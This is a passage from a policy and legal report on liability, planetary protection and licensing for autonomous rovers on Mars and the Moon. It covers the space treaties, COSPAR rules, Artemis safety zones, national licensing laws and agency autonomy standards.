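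Without that definition, India would need to know why the rover left its marked area. If its wheels slipped on sand and its estimate of its position drifted, the company might be at fault for planning a long drive without a way to correct the error. If the cause was a malfunction nobody could have expected, the company might have done nothing wrong. Treating every departure as the company's fault would also give companies a reason to mark out larger areas, which their rovers would be less likely to leave.

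**The operator skipped a test.** Suppose the company's own test plan included driving the rover towards thin, flat objects, and managers cancelled that test to save time. This is the easiest version for India, provided it can get the test records. JPL left some of Perseverance's new driving features switched off because it couldn't finish testing them, and India could cite that as an example of what a careful operator does. But India would still have to show that the cancelled test would probably have revealed the problem. Skipping a radio test, for example, would also be careless, but it wouldn't explain why the rover mistook a solar panel for smooth ground.

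**A warning reached Earth, but the reply came too late.** Some data can get through during solar conjunction, when Mars is near its farthest from Earth and a signal takes about 20 minutes each way. Suppose the rover photographs an unfamiliar shape, sends the picture to Earth, and hits the panel 30 minutes later. Even an instant reply would arrive about 10 minutes after the collision.

The team's failure to reply therefore didn't cause the damage. India would do better to ask why the company let the rover keep driving after it found something worth reporting. If the picture had arrived a day before the collision, the company would have to justify not sending a command to stop. It might cite the risk of a garbled command, but it could have avoided that risk by parking the rover beforehand.

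The table compares how the two approaches to fault handle these facts.

| Facts | Fault needs a human decision at the time | Fault can lie in earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The rover stayed within its plan | Nobody is at fault | The company probably is, because it set no keep-out zone |
| The rover left its approved area | Nobody is at fault | It depends on why the rover left |
| The company skipped a relevant test | Nobody is at fault, which is hard to defend | The company is at fault |
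| The warning came 30 minutes before the collision | People could decide, but too late to help | The company may be at fault for not making the rover stop |
| A careful company used software that later changed itself | Nobody is at fault | Possibly nobody, unless using such software there was itself careless |

Suppose the rover breaks a wall that an Indian robot made by fusing Martian soil. The Liability Convention's only definition of "space object" is that the term includes the object's component parts, its launch vehicle and the launch vehicle's parts. Nobody launched the soil, so the wall may not be a space object. Article III covers damage only to a space object or to people or property on board, and absolute liability covers only damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The wall might therefore fall outside both.

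India could then rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers damage to another State on a celestial body, whether or not the thing damaged is a space object. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that the article doesn't explicitly require fault. India might therefore find it easier to claim for a soil wall than for a lander, which the drafters surely didn't intend. A tribunal might avoid that result by reading a fault requirement into Article VII, or by treating the wall as part of the mission that built it.

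Article VIII of the treaty offers some support for protecting the wall, because it preserves the ownership of objects launched into space, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". But that phrase may cover only things assembled from parts people brought with them. Australia could also argue that India doesn't own the soil, since no State may claim territory on Mars. India would have a much stronger claim to any Indian sensors in the wall.

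### Proposed repairs

If an operator cannot intervene during a blackout, a liability rule can change only what the operator does beforehand. A reform is useful here if it makes the operator test the rover more, limit it more carefully, or park it.

Li proposes three changes to the Convention. The first would add to the list of launching States any State that procures or controls the AI running a spacecraft, and would extend the term "launching State" to private companies. A company that writes or runs the software would then have to consider the damage it might cause, and victims would have more parties to claim against. But the Convention excludes damage to a launching State's own nationals, so each State added to the list could leave more victims without a claim, unless that exclusion changed too.

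His second change concerns damage on Earth. A launching State would remain absolutely liable if nobody had properly certified the spacecraft's AI, but otherwise it would pay only if it was at fault. This wouldn't affect the collision on Mars, but it could matter if a robot brings samples home and its capsule lands in the wrong country. The change looks like a mistake because people on the ground have no more control over the capsule than they had in 1972, and the State can still choose whether to let software steer it. Absolute liability also gives the State a reason to look for dangers that certification missed. Li would at least keep the current rule until widely accepted standards exist.

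His third proposal, the most useful for Mars, would set standards of care that depend on how much autonomy the AI has, with stricter requirements where people have little control. For example, the standards could require a keep-out zone around other missions' equipment. A company would then know before launch what it had to do, and a commission could judge its conduct against those standards.

An amendment would bind only the States that accept it, and Chatzipanagiotis, like the Belfer Center, thinks new binding rules are unrealistic. He prefers non-binding international standards, which a commission could still use to judge fault. In Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, Gabriele Redigonda suggests starting with the UN's 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Those guidelines mostly concern satellites and debris, so they would be of little help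 with a rover operating near a lander. *Navigating AI-lien terrain* (2024) proposes building regulation from the bottom up, which might let operators of surface robots start by writing down their own practices, at the risk that they would choose standards they already meet.

Strict liability would go further by making the launching State pay for damage in space without proof of fault. Its main advantage is that it affects whether an operator drives at all, as well as how carefully. Suppose driving through solar conjunction is worth $1 million to the company but carries a 1% chance of destroying a $300 million lander, an expected loss of $3 million.

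**Expected damage = 1% × $300 million = $3 million**

Under fault liability, if the company expects a commission to find that it took reasonable care, it expects to pay nothing, so it drives the rover. Under strict liability, if Australia passes the cost on to it, the company would expect to pay $3 million for a benefit of $1 million, so it would park the rover. A commission could reach the same result under fault liability by deciding that driving there was careless in itself. But the commission would need to know the odds of a collision, which the company is most likely to know.

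Chatzipanagiotis opposes strict liability between spacefaring States because neither is a bystander. This argument is persuasive when two moving rovers collide, since each State would have to pay for the other's damage, but less so for a lander that cannot get out of the way. But strict liability would also give India less reason to publish the exact position of its solar panels, because it would know that it would be paid in any case.

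**Presumed fault** would be a compromise in which the launching State would have to pay unless it proved that it and its operator had taken proper care. This suits Mars because the operator holds the evidence. The operator would have a strong reason to keep test results and to make the rover store a good record of its actions, because it could lose the case without them. But a careful operator might also lose if the collision destroyed its rover before the records reached Earth.

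The 1929 Warsaw Convention used a similar rule for airlines, which could escape liability by proving that they had taken all necessary measures or that it was impossible to take them. Copying the second defence unchanged would be unwise, because an operator could argue that the signal delay had made it impossible to stop the rover. The rule would need to include any measures the operator could have taken from the start of the mission, as with supervision.

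Presumed fault seems the best of these changes to the rules for damage to a stationary lander. States could adopt it without amending the Convention, because Article XXIII allows agreements that supplement or extend the Convention's rules. India and Australia could accept presumed fault between themselves before their robots begin working in the same area.

Insurers can influence an operator before any damage occurs by requiring tests or a parked rover as a condition of cover. But they have no history of collisions on Mars to base prices on, and a company that pays the same premium however it behaves has little reason to take extra care. In *Space Liability*, Lulu Makapela warns that the cost of insurance can keep out new operators, particularly in developing countries. She suggests that governments share the risk or provide financial guarantees. That would help these companies start, but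 it would also weaken their reason to avoid damage unless the government set its own conditions.

Chatzipanagiotis puts more weight on insurance that the owner of the damaged property buys. If India had insured its lander, it could recover its loss without proving anyone's fault, even in cases where he thinks no State is liable. But this insurance would give the Australian company no extra reason to be careful. The insurer might want to recover its money from those responsible, but under the Convention it would need a State to bring the claim.

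**Waivers between mission partners** are agreements not to claim against each other for damage, like the one between the International Space Station partners. Each partner covers its own losses, which avoids long disputes over fault and gives it a reason to protect its own equipment. But a waiver also removes the threat of having to pay for damage to a partner's equipment. Partners who plan their work together can still keep each other careful, because each can refuse to approve a drive near its own machines. Two operators who just happen to be in the same part of Mars have no such arrangement, so a waiver between them could leave the lander's owner with the whole loss and no say in how the rover drove. A waiver also binds only the States that agree to it, so the Australian company couldn't use one it had signed with its own partners to defeat India's claim.

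## What if the harm is to a world's environment or to another mission's work?

A rover can do serious harm without breaking anyone's property. If it carried bacteria from Earth into wet Martian soil, scientists might never know whether life they later found there was Martian. If it drove past another team's seismometer, it could spoil weeks of measurements without damaging the instrument. The rules on compensation don't fit such harm well.

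Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty fits it better. It places three duties on States, for their own missions as well as private ones:

- They must conduct their space activities "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties to the treaty.
- They must explore other worlds in a way that avoids "harmful contamination".
- If a State has reason to believe that an activity it or its nationals plan would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other States' peaceful activities, it must consult them before going ahead.

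A State that expects to suffer the interference may also ask for consultation. The treaty doesn't define any of these phrases, and it gives neither side a veto.

### Why delay matters differently here

Once a rover's wheel carrying bacteria touches wet ground, people on Earth can no longer prevent contamination, because nobody can collect the bacteria again, even though they might take years to spread. At top speed, Perseverance would cover the last metre to that ground in 25 seconds, which is too little time for anyone on Earth to stop it.

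Governments need weeks or months to consult each other about possible interference with another mission, while a rover can pick a new path in seconds. Signals reach the Moon faster than Mars, but this would barely help because the consultation takes far longer than the signals do. Governments therefore have to consult in advance about what a robot may do, including where it may go, how close it may come to other machines, and for how long.

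### The COSPAR policy

Space agencies mostly rely on the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, when deciding what counts as harmful contamination. The current edition of COSPAR's planetary protection policy (2026), published in January, has five categories.

| Category | Typical missions | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter's moon Io, some asteroids | No limits on microbes |
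| II | The Moon, Venus, comets | Short reports; Moon landers also list certain organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | A low risk of crashing there, or a clean spacecraft |
| IV | Landers and rovers on Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Cleanrooms, limits on microbes, a list of organic materials |
| V | Missions that bring samples back | For Mars, sealed containment and no crash on return |

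An ordinary Mars rover is allowed to carry up to 500,000 bacterial spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces. Engineers count spores, a dormant form of bacteria, because they are among the hardest microbes to kill.

The limit is much stricter for a "special region", a place where organisms from Earth are likely to multiply or where Martian life could well exist. COSPAR assumes that Earth life can multiply only where the temperature is at least −28°C while the water activity is at least 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water is available to organisms. It is 1 for pure water, and salt lowers it, so some brines are liquid but too salty to be habitable.

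A rover that enters a special region may have only 30 spores on its surfaces:

**300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30 spores**

Engineers estimate the 30 by counting spores before sterilising the hardware and then applying the known effect of the treatment. If the rover lands outside the region and drives in, engineers may sterilise only the parts that will touch it, provided the team can keep them clean until then.

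All of this happens before launch, based on an assumption about where the rover will go. If driving software takes an ordinary rover into a special region, the rover could arrive with 10,000 times the permitted number of spores.

COSPAR's stated aim is to protect the Earth and the scientific study of life and its origins. Its period of protection is 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years for icy worlds. People who think Martian microbes deserve protection for their own sake will find this aim too narrow, and the term "harmful contamination" in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty can be read to include harm to the microbes themselves.

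The rules are looser where contamination seems unlikely. A mission to an icy world can drop to Category II if its team shows that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a warm enough environment within 1,000 years. COSPAR cites such a calculation for Dragonfly, the rotorcraft NASA plans to fly on Titan.

COSPAR describes its planetary protection policy as voluntary and not legally binding, but agencies make it binding on their own projects. NASA (2026) lists a directive for robotic missions that took effect in September 2021 with a term of five years, and European agencies have had a common engineering standard since 2019. Neither automatically covers a company flying its own mission, so the company's government has to impose the requirements. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty does bind States, so a State that ignored COSPAR's policy would need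 another way to show that it had avoided harmful contamination.

### A dark patch during a contact gap

Suppose a rover built to the ordinary standard is driving on Mars, 14 hours before its next relay pass. Its cameras show a dark, damp-looking patch 30 m ahead that isn't on any map. The rover's next action depends on the rule its operators gave it.

The rover could photograph the patch and stay where it is until people reply. The wait would be at least 14 hours, or up to two weeks during solar conjunction, and a patch of brine might dry up in that time. Shadows and dark sand would also cause false alarms. If the software raised one every 2 km and each delayed the rover by a sol, a rover that drove as far as Perseverance has (42 km) would lose 21 sols, or about 1% of its time, which seems a small loss.

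Stopping also carries a small risk. Curiosity and Perseverance run on nuclear generators that give off roughly 2,000 watts of heat, and a rover parked above shallow ice might warm it. COSPAR wants missions to consider special regions the spacecraft itself creates. A better rule would have the rover back up along its own tracks before it waits.

The rover can **avoid a mapped zone** that scientists have marked as suspicious. It loses no time, but the team gives up close study of what may be the most interesting ground in the area. The zone also needs a margin for navigation errors, because a rover whose position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled could be 20 m off after a kilometre. A map wouldn't help with the patch in this example, because nobody had seen it.

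**Onboard software decides.** The rover examines the patch and drives on if the software classifies it as dry. When the software is right, this rule loses the least science. But a photograph doesn't show temperature or water activity, and engineers have no undisputed examples of liquid water on the Martian surface to test the software with. Where no more specific limit applies, COSPAR's general limit on the chance of contaminating a world is 1 in 1,000. If the software missed 1 in 100 wet sites and contact always led to contamination, the risk from meeting a single wet site could be ten times that limit. Contact probably wouldn't always contaminate a site, since ultraviolet light kills many microbes on exposed surfaces, but nobody knows how much this reduces the risk.

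| Rule | Lost science | Risk of contamination | At the unmapped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A sol or more per alarm, and perhaps a short-lived event | Low, if the software notices the patch | The rover waits |
| Avoid a mapped zone | Close study of everything in the zone | Low for known sites, unknown for others | The rover may drive through |
| Let software judge | Little, when it is right | Depends on an error rate nobody can measure | The rover may drive through |

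The best arrangement is probably to combine mapped zones with stopping for anything unexpected, and to let software halt the rover but never clear it to proceed. A bad choice here could do more than waste a little time, so the usual case for letting a rover choose its own targets doesn't apply. Some science would still be possible. Once people have looked at the pictures, they could send the rover to within about 7 m, close enough for a laser instrument like Curiosity's to analyse the patch without touching it.

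*Robotic Ambassadors* (Roy, 2025) lists contamination caused by a robot's own decision among the unsettled questions of liability and responsibility, and proposes an international registry of autonomous space robots. Responsibility seems more settled than the paper suggests, because Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to explore in a way that avoids contamination, and choosing the rules a rover follows is part of how a State explores.

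### Curiosity and the dark streaks

NASA has faced a similar choice, with more time to decide. In 2011 scientists reported dark streaks that lengthen down some Martian slopes in warm seasons and then fade. In 2015 another team found signs of hydrated salts in them, which suggested flowing brine. Curiosity was climbing Mount Sharp, which had possible streaks, and in 2016 NASA debated how close the rover could get without risking contamination.

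Curiosity wasn't clean enough to touch a special region. The plan was to keep its drill bits sterile in a sealed box until it reached Mars. Before launch, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit in case the rover had trouble doing so later. They did not first ask Catharine Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer. NASA then restricted the mission to places without water or ice near the surface.

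Some scientists thought such limits were too strict. Alberto Fairén and colleagues argued in 2017 that robots should search special regions before astronauts arrive with far more microbes. Conley and her predecessor John Rummel replied that nobody had shown that proper cleaning was unaffordable. They also warned that identifying Martian life by its genetic sequence would be risky at a site already contaminated from Earth. Their reply is persuasive for a rover still being designed, but less useful for one already on Mars, because nobody can clean it there.

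The Curiosity team studied the slopes from a distance. Later in 2017, Colin Dundas and colleagues found from orbital images that the streaks stop at about the angle where dry sand stops sliding, so they may contain little or no water. Nobody had this evidence in 2016, so the caution then was not a mistake. The episode is only a partial precedent, because orbiters had spotted the streaks while the rover was still kilometres away. People had months to argue, so the radio delay didn't matter.

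### The tardigrades on Beresheet

When the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019, it was carrying a few thousand tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long that can survive for years in a dried, dormant state. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, had put them in a miniature library it supplied for the flight. Its founder, Nova Spivack, later said the foundation hadn't told SpaceIL, the lander's operator. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licensed the launch from Florida, didn't know either. The news came out that August.

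Beresheet's crash on the Moon probably did little harm, though the lander carried dried tardigrades. COSPAR set no limit on microbes for Moon landers, and dried tardigrades can't revive without water. In 2021 Alejandra Traspas and Mark Burchell reported using a gun to fire frozen tardigrades into sand. None survived impacts much above 900 metres per second, and the shock of Beresheet's crash was probably worse.

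The incident was more serious as a failure of supervision. A signal reached Beresheet in 1.3 seconds, but its controllers didn't know the animals were on board, and no command could have removed them anyway. The animals would have reached the Moon even if the landing had gone perfectly. The only good time to find them was before launch, in a review of the payload.

COSPAR's current policy might still miss the few thousand tardigrades aboard Beresheet. It recommends that landers near the lunar poles or in permanently shadowed craters list their organic materials, including those in subsidiary payloads, but only above 1 kg, and the tardigrades weighed far less. Beresheet was also heading for a plain far from either pole, where the list only needs to cover volatile materials, leftover propellant and exhaust.

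### Safety zones

The most developed proposal for handling interference between missions is the safety zone in the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020. A safety zone is an area around a mission where its normal work, or an accident, could reasonably be expected to cause harmful interference. The State running the mission announces the zone, and other signatories agree to coordinate with that State before entering. The zone should be no larger than the activity justifies, should end when the activity does, and must respect the Outer Space Treaty's guarantee of free access to all areas of the Moon.

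By May 2026 there were 67 signatories, according to NASA. China and Russia, which plan a lunar station together, have not signed. Critics fear that a safety zone could become a territorial claim, which Article II of the treaty forbids. Osada (2022) reports in *Governance of Space Resources Activities* that ESA stayed out as an organisation partly because it preferred to negotiate at the UN, although many of its member States have signed.

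The worry about territory is most convincing where good sites are scarce. A circle 200 m across would barely restrict other missions on an open plain, but it might take up most of the useful ground on a crater rim with near-constant sunlight.

Even supporters admit that the idea is vague. Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, says in *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'* that zones "could be small, could be big", and asks what makes interference harmful. That depends on the activity. When Apollo 12 landed in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the Surveyor 3 probe about 160 m away. The Space Review's *International lunar consultations* (2026) notes that methane from a landing can travel much farther and contaminate permanently shadowed craters. A zone of a few hundred metres would not prevent that.

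A zone also has to be on the other robot's map to protect a mission. If a State announces or enlarges a zone while a rover is out of contact, the rover's map will be out of date and it could drive into the zone.

### Two robots whose States share no data

At a workshop on the Accords in Lima in May 2026, David Reinecke of the US State Department asked how you can talk about avoiding interference if you don't know where another mission is (El Comercio, *Todo el mundo sabe de la misión, pero qué son los Acuerdos*, 2026). The United States and China both plan missions to the lunar south pole, and a NASA official has said that the agency hasn't approached China or Russia about joining the Accords, because of limits on its dealings with them.

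Suppose two such rovers are driving toward each other on Mars, each at 4 cm a second, and detect each other by camera at 20 m. They will collide in 250 seconds. Even when Mars is nearest, a signal takes six minutes to reach Earth and return, so the rovers have to avoid the collision themselves.

Two rovers from different missions could each treat the other as a rock and steer around it. That would often work, but if both are moving, they can swerve the same way. A camera also can't show that the other machine is trying to detect faint radio signals or needs the ground to stay still.

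A shared default rule would be safer. Ships from hostile countries avoid collisions without exchanging their plans because they follow the same rules of navigation. Rovers might similarly be required to stop 50 m from any unfamiliar machine, back away along their own tracks, and wait for human instructions, which would need no data from the other machine's operator. But a State could park a rover on a valuable ridge and keep everyone else 50 m away, in effect creating a safety zone that nobody had agreed to.

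Robots could also broadcast their position and the distance they need others to keep, as ships do with radio beacons. Operators would have to agree on a frequency and message format, but they wouldn't have to share mission plans. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, is a natural place to agree on the frequency, since China, Russia and the United States all belong to it. Its members passed their first top-level resolution on lunar exploration in November 2026. IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026) reports that ten countries have filed frequencies for projects on or around the Moon, though those filings don't show where a rover is.

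Public registers could help with that. The Lima workshop discussed a decentralised database of mission locations, times and objectives. The Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, CRP, Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026) reports that the Lunar Policy Platform praised the foundation's own register, the Lunar Ledger, in a paper it presented to a UN committee. When a robot loses contact, a register should show the whole area where it may go before its next contact, not just its last known position, because at 4 cm a second a rover could be 2 km away after 14 hours.

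### What ATLAC has produced

China, Russia and the United States all take part in the Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation (ATLAC), which the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up in 2024. The team is meant to recommend how to improve consultation about lunar missions, including whether to create an international mechanism for it. The final report is due in 2027 or 2028, according to UNOOSA, the committee's secretariat. The team works by consensus, so one State can block a recommendation. Its work does not change the duty to consult under Article IX.

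In April 2026 ten States asked the team to discuss a consultation mechanism formally and test it in tabletop simulations. Others preferred a framework limited to definitions and information exchange. In June the members agreed to keep discussing whether to establish a mechanism at all, and what its scope might be. The co-chairs have also identified five jobs it could do:

- share information before missions
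- manage harmful interference
- coordinate what happens to equipment at the end of a mission
- align technical standards
- develop shared scientific baselines

That is useful groundwork, but it doesn't yet give engineers a distance or a default action to program into a robot.

Delegates have spent much time debating whether States should "share" information or "exchange" it, which The Space Review presents as a reason for slow progress. The distinction still matters, because a State can share information on its own, while an exchange obliges the other side to reply, and avoiding a collision may depend on that reply.

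One proposal before the team would adapt the specially protected areas of the Antarctic Treaty System to places such as permanently shadowed craters and the radio-quiet far side of the Moon, without anyone claiming sovereignty. This would suit autonomous robots particularly well because operators could load the fixed boundaries before launch, and a robot that knew its own position could stay outside them during any gap in contact.

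## What do regulators ask of operators who will lose contact?

A company will load fixed boundaries into its robot before launch if it wants to, or if its government insists, usually through a space licence. But none of the national licensing rules discussed here appears to set a maximum gap in contact or list the decisions a robot may take for itself. A French rule that operators must be able to command their spacecraft and an American rule about switching off radios come closest to requiring a way to stop a robot. Governments can attach stricter conditions to an individual licence, though they rarely publish them in full.

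Space agencies have more precise rules for their own robots, and regulators on Earth have rules for drones and ships that lose their operators.

### The gap in American law

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio transmissions, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that observe the Earth. No agency has clear authority over what a company's robot does on the Moon or Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces the attempts to assign that authority. Congress asked for a plan in 2015, and the Obama administration chose the Department of Transportation. A bill that would have given the authority to Commerce almost passed in 2018, and a proposal from the Biden administration stalled in 2023.

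For now, the closest equivalent to a licence for a rover is the FAA's prelaunch payload review. The FAA's *Payload Reviews* lists the information a company must provide, including the payload's owner and operator, any hazardous materials, and the point in the flight when the launch company gives up control. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, adds the intended operations over the payload's lifetime and any plans for disposal. The FAA can ask for more, but the list does not include how long a robot can manage without contact or what it would do during that time.

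In 2016 the FAA used this review to approve a lunar lander that the company Moon Express planned but never flew. The company had first made voluntary promises about matters that no US agency regulated.

An executive order of August 2025, the White House's *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025), gave Commerce 150 days to propose a way of authorising such missions. Commerce published the current version in March 2026 as the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). It describes a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification", which would work like this:

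1. The company describes where and when it will operate and when it will finish. It promises to report any material change.
2. Other agencies have 30 days to object or propose conditions, and can ask for up to 60 more.
3. Commerce decides within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree. It must approve the mission unless the company is unlikely to keep its commitments, or the mission threatens national security, international obligations or safety in a way that conditions can't fix.
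4. After approval, the company may only have to send periodic attestations, which are formal statements that it is complying, and limited reports. Officials can look more closely if the mission changes, if they have credible signs of a breach, or if a new security or safety concern arises.
5. If the company doesn't correct a breach, Commerce can revoke the certificate.

The proposal contains no maximum contact gap, no required ability to stop a robot and no limit on onboard decisions.

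An agency could still propose such limits as conditions for one mission. It would have to show that the risk is specific and compelling, that the condition would work, that the government can't already deal with the risk, and that nothing less restrictive would do. Suppose a company wants to explore near a working NASA lander, and NASA asks that its rover stay 50 m away whenever it is out of contact. That condition would probably pass, since the lander can't move and a collision is an obvious danger. A general limit on what the rover may decide, meant to guard against mistakes nobody has thought of, would probably fail the first test. This is a weakness when the machine may meet things its designers didn't expect.

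The duty to report changes is more promising. Under the proposal, a change to "safety-critical systems" may count as material, so a company might have to tell Commerce before sending new driving software to a rover on Mars. The company probably wouldn't have to report each new route the rover chose inside the area the company had described.

### A certificate without legal force

Commerce began piloting the certification in August 2026. Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary and that a certificate issued during the pilot has no direct legal effect. The certificate may include recommended best practices, so the pilot would be an easy place to test a rule for contact gaps. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, in November the office chose four participants and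 published a draft application form for comment.

Reactions to the proposal have mostly concerned paperwork. SpacePolicyOnline reports that Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, wanted to know whether it would avoid unnecessary burdens. *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (Swope, 2026) warns that the proposal may add to the uncertainty it aims to reduce. For a robot on another world, the larger problem is that a company can decline to take part. The proposal only allows Commerce to work with other agencies to "maintain insight" into such missions, which seems a weak way to meet the treaty's duty of continuing supervision.

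Revoking a certificate with no legal effect also does the company little harm. Commerce suggests that the FCC make compliance with the certificate a condition of the company's radio licence. The FCC could then act against a company that broke its promises, but the FCC would decide whether to do this.

The FCC already has a rule on stopping, but it covers only radios. A radio station in space must have a dependable way to stop transmitting, such as a limited battery life, a timer or a command from the ground (CustomsMobile's *§ 25.207*, text in force in February 2026). The rule for amateur radio is stricter, because the station must be able to stop by remote command whenever the FCC orders it (eCFR's *§ 97.207 Space station*). The first rule is more practical at a distance because it allows a timer, which works even if the robot can't receive commands from Earth.

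Both rules exist to prevent radio interference. If the FCC used them to punish a company whose rover had strayed, the rover would stop transmitting but could keep driving, with nobody receiving its reports. A useful order would make the rover stop driving while its radio stayed on.

### Japan, Luxembourg and France

Japan's government has clearer powers. The Space Activities Act of 2016 requires a permit to control a spacecraft from Japan, and it defines spacecraft to include objects placed on other celestial bodies. A rover operator therefore needs a permit for the whole mission, based on a government-approved plan. Officials can demand reports, enter the operator's offices, inspect its records, order it to correct a breach and revoke its permit. Operating without a permit is a crime.

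The Act addresses loss of control only when the loss looks permanent. If an accident leaves an operator unable to control its spacecraft, with no prospect of recovery, the operator must promptly tell the government what happened and provide information that helps to locate the spacecraft. The permit then lapses. This is sensible for a dead satellite but fits less well with a rover whose radio has failed but whose software is still driving, because the permit would end while the activity and Japan's duties under the treaty continued.

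A second Japanese law, passed in 2021, covers companies that explore for or extract space resources. The company must state the purpose, period, place and method of the work, and the government normally publishes the plan. Publication would help another operator avoid the site, even if the two robots could not contact each other. Neither law appears to limit gaps in contact or what software may decide.

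Luxembourg relies more on the company's own management. Under its 2017 law on space resources, a company needs written authorisation from the government, and its application must assess the risks of the mission. The company must also show that it has sound finances, clear lines of responsibility and procedures for managing risk. Ministers are responsible for supervising the mission continuously, but the law doesn't say how often they must inspect the company or receive data from its robot.

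The penalties are severe for such a general law. Operating without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €1.25 million. Breaking the terms of an authorisation can bring up to one year in prison and a fine of up to €500,000. A court can also order the company to stop the operation and fine it up to €1 million for each day that it doesn't. That daily penalty is a good reason to keep a working "stop" command, although no article requires one.

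One flight has already involved both countries. The Japanese company ispace launched its Resilience lander in January 2025 with a small rover, Tenacious, which its European subsidiary had built in Luxembourg. Japan was responsible for authorising the lander and Luxembourg for the rover. Both machines were lost when Resilience crashed on the Moon that June, so neither government had to supervise a working rover.

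France comes closest to requiring that operators be able to intervene. Its technical rules for licensed space operations, first issued in 2011, say that an operator must be able to receive information about its spacecraft's condition and send it commands throughout the operation. It is more reasonable to read this as requiring a working way to command the spacecraft whenever contact is possible, because a strict reading would rule out any mission that passes behind a planet. On the more reasonable reading, a rover could wait 14 hours for a relay pass, but a company couldn't launch one without a receiver. The French rules are mainly about spacecraft in Earth orbit, where operators need to send commands to avoid collisions and to dispose of satellites at the end of their missions.

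### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Union has no common space licence yet. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. Under the proposal, national authorities would authorise and supervise operators to common standards, and could investigate breaches and impose fines.

The EU Space Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament's industry committee backed an amended version by 72 votes to one on 19 November 2026, and Parliament must still negotiate with the member states. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* describes rules on collisions, cybersecurity, debris and light pollution. These are mostly problems of Earth orbit, and a rule about avoiding satellites gives little guidance on how a rover should behave beside a lander.

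WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) reports that, under one of the committee's changes, some applications could count as approved if the authority missed its deadline. Commerce's presumption of approval similarly turns a regulator's inaction into consent. That may be tolerable for a satellite that people can command several times a day. But nobody can interrupt a lander's descent, so an official who runs out of time before launch has lost the best opportunity to require another test.

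### Engineering rules inside the agencies

Space agencies have had to think harder about losing contact because they fly most of the robots. ESA, national agencies and European companies write shared standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its 2008 standard on operating spacecraft defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The examples below match these levels only approximately, since their operators didn't use the European scale.

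| Level | What the machine can do | Approximate example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | People control it in real time, with stored commands for safety | The Lunokhod rovers |
| E2 | It follows a timetable of commands that people wrote | Perseverance's fixed schedules before October 2023 |
| E3 | It responds to events using procedures that people wrote | AutoNav steering around a rock |
| E4 | It receives a goal and makes or changes its own plan | CADRE's rovers, as JPL designed them |

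Perseverance's Onboard Planner falls between E3 and E4. It can rebuild the day's schedule, but it can't add observations.

The standard grades responses to failure separately. At level F1, a spacecraft isolates the fault and puts itself into a safe state, as in safe mode. At F2, it recovers and continues the mission, as NASA's Cassini would have done if an engine had failed while it was entering orbit around Saturn.

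Each project must also specify how long its spacecraft can go without contact, with separate periods for normal work, for storing data, and for staying safe after a failure. The licensing rules don't include these periods. If they did, a regulator could see from one line of an application that a Mars rover able to survive alone for only ten days would be a poor choice for a mission with a two-week solar conjunction.

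A licence shouldn't depend on the E-level alone, because the scale measures independence, not danger. Schiaparelli's landing software followed a fixed procedure, well short of E4, and destroyed the lander. AEGIS chooses for itself which rock to target with the laser, but a mistake has minor consequences.

NASA's software engineering requirements focus more on what could go wrong. For software that could cause a hazard or the loss of a mission, they say, among other things, that it must:

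- start in a known safe state and be able to return the machine to one
- check its inputs and outputs for errors
- reject commands that arrive out of order if obeying them would be dangerous
- detect accidental changes to its memory and recover from them
- respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event

The last requirement restates the decision-loop rule in engineering terms. The error check would have been relevant to ESA's Schiaparelli mission, whose software accepted an altitude below ground level.

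NASA also sorts its robotic missions into four risk classes, from A, where it accepts the least risk, to D. The class affects how much testing, spare equipment and outside review a project needs. A NASA group in West Virginia, independent of the developers, checks the most critical software. NASA's guidance on risk classes has called for telemetry during critical events, which Mars Polar Lander lacked.

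These NASA rules are more useful for governing a robot out of contact than anything in the licensing laws, but they are limited as regulation. NASA can waive them, so a project team under pressure asks its own colleagues for the waiver. The rules also don't bind a private company unless a contract includes them, and when NASA buys space on a commercial lander, it leaves much of the engineering to the seller.

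Without copying the standards in full, a licensing office could ask the company for the same few answers, such as how long the robot can stay safe alone and which hazards its software must handle without help. The office would still need staff who could judge the answers.

### Drones that lose their link

A drone would fall if it switched off when it lost contact with its pilot, so European product rules require many small drones to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. A common sequence is to hover for a few seconds, climb, return to the take-off point and land.

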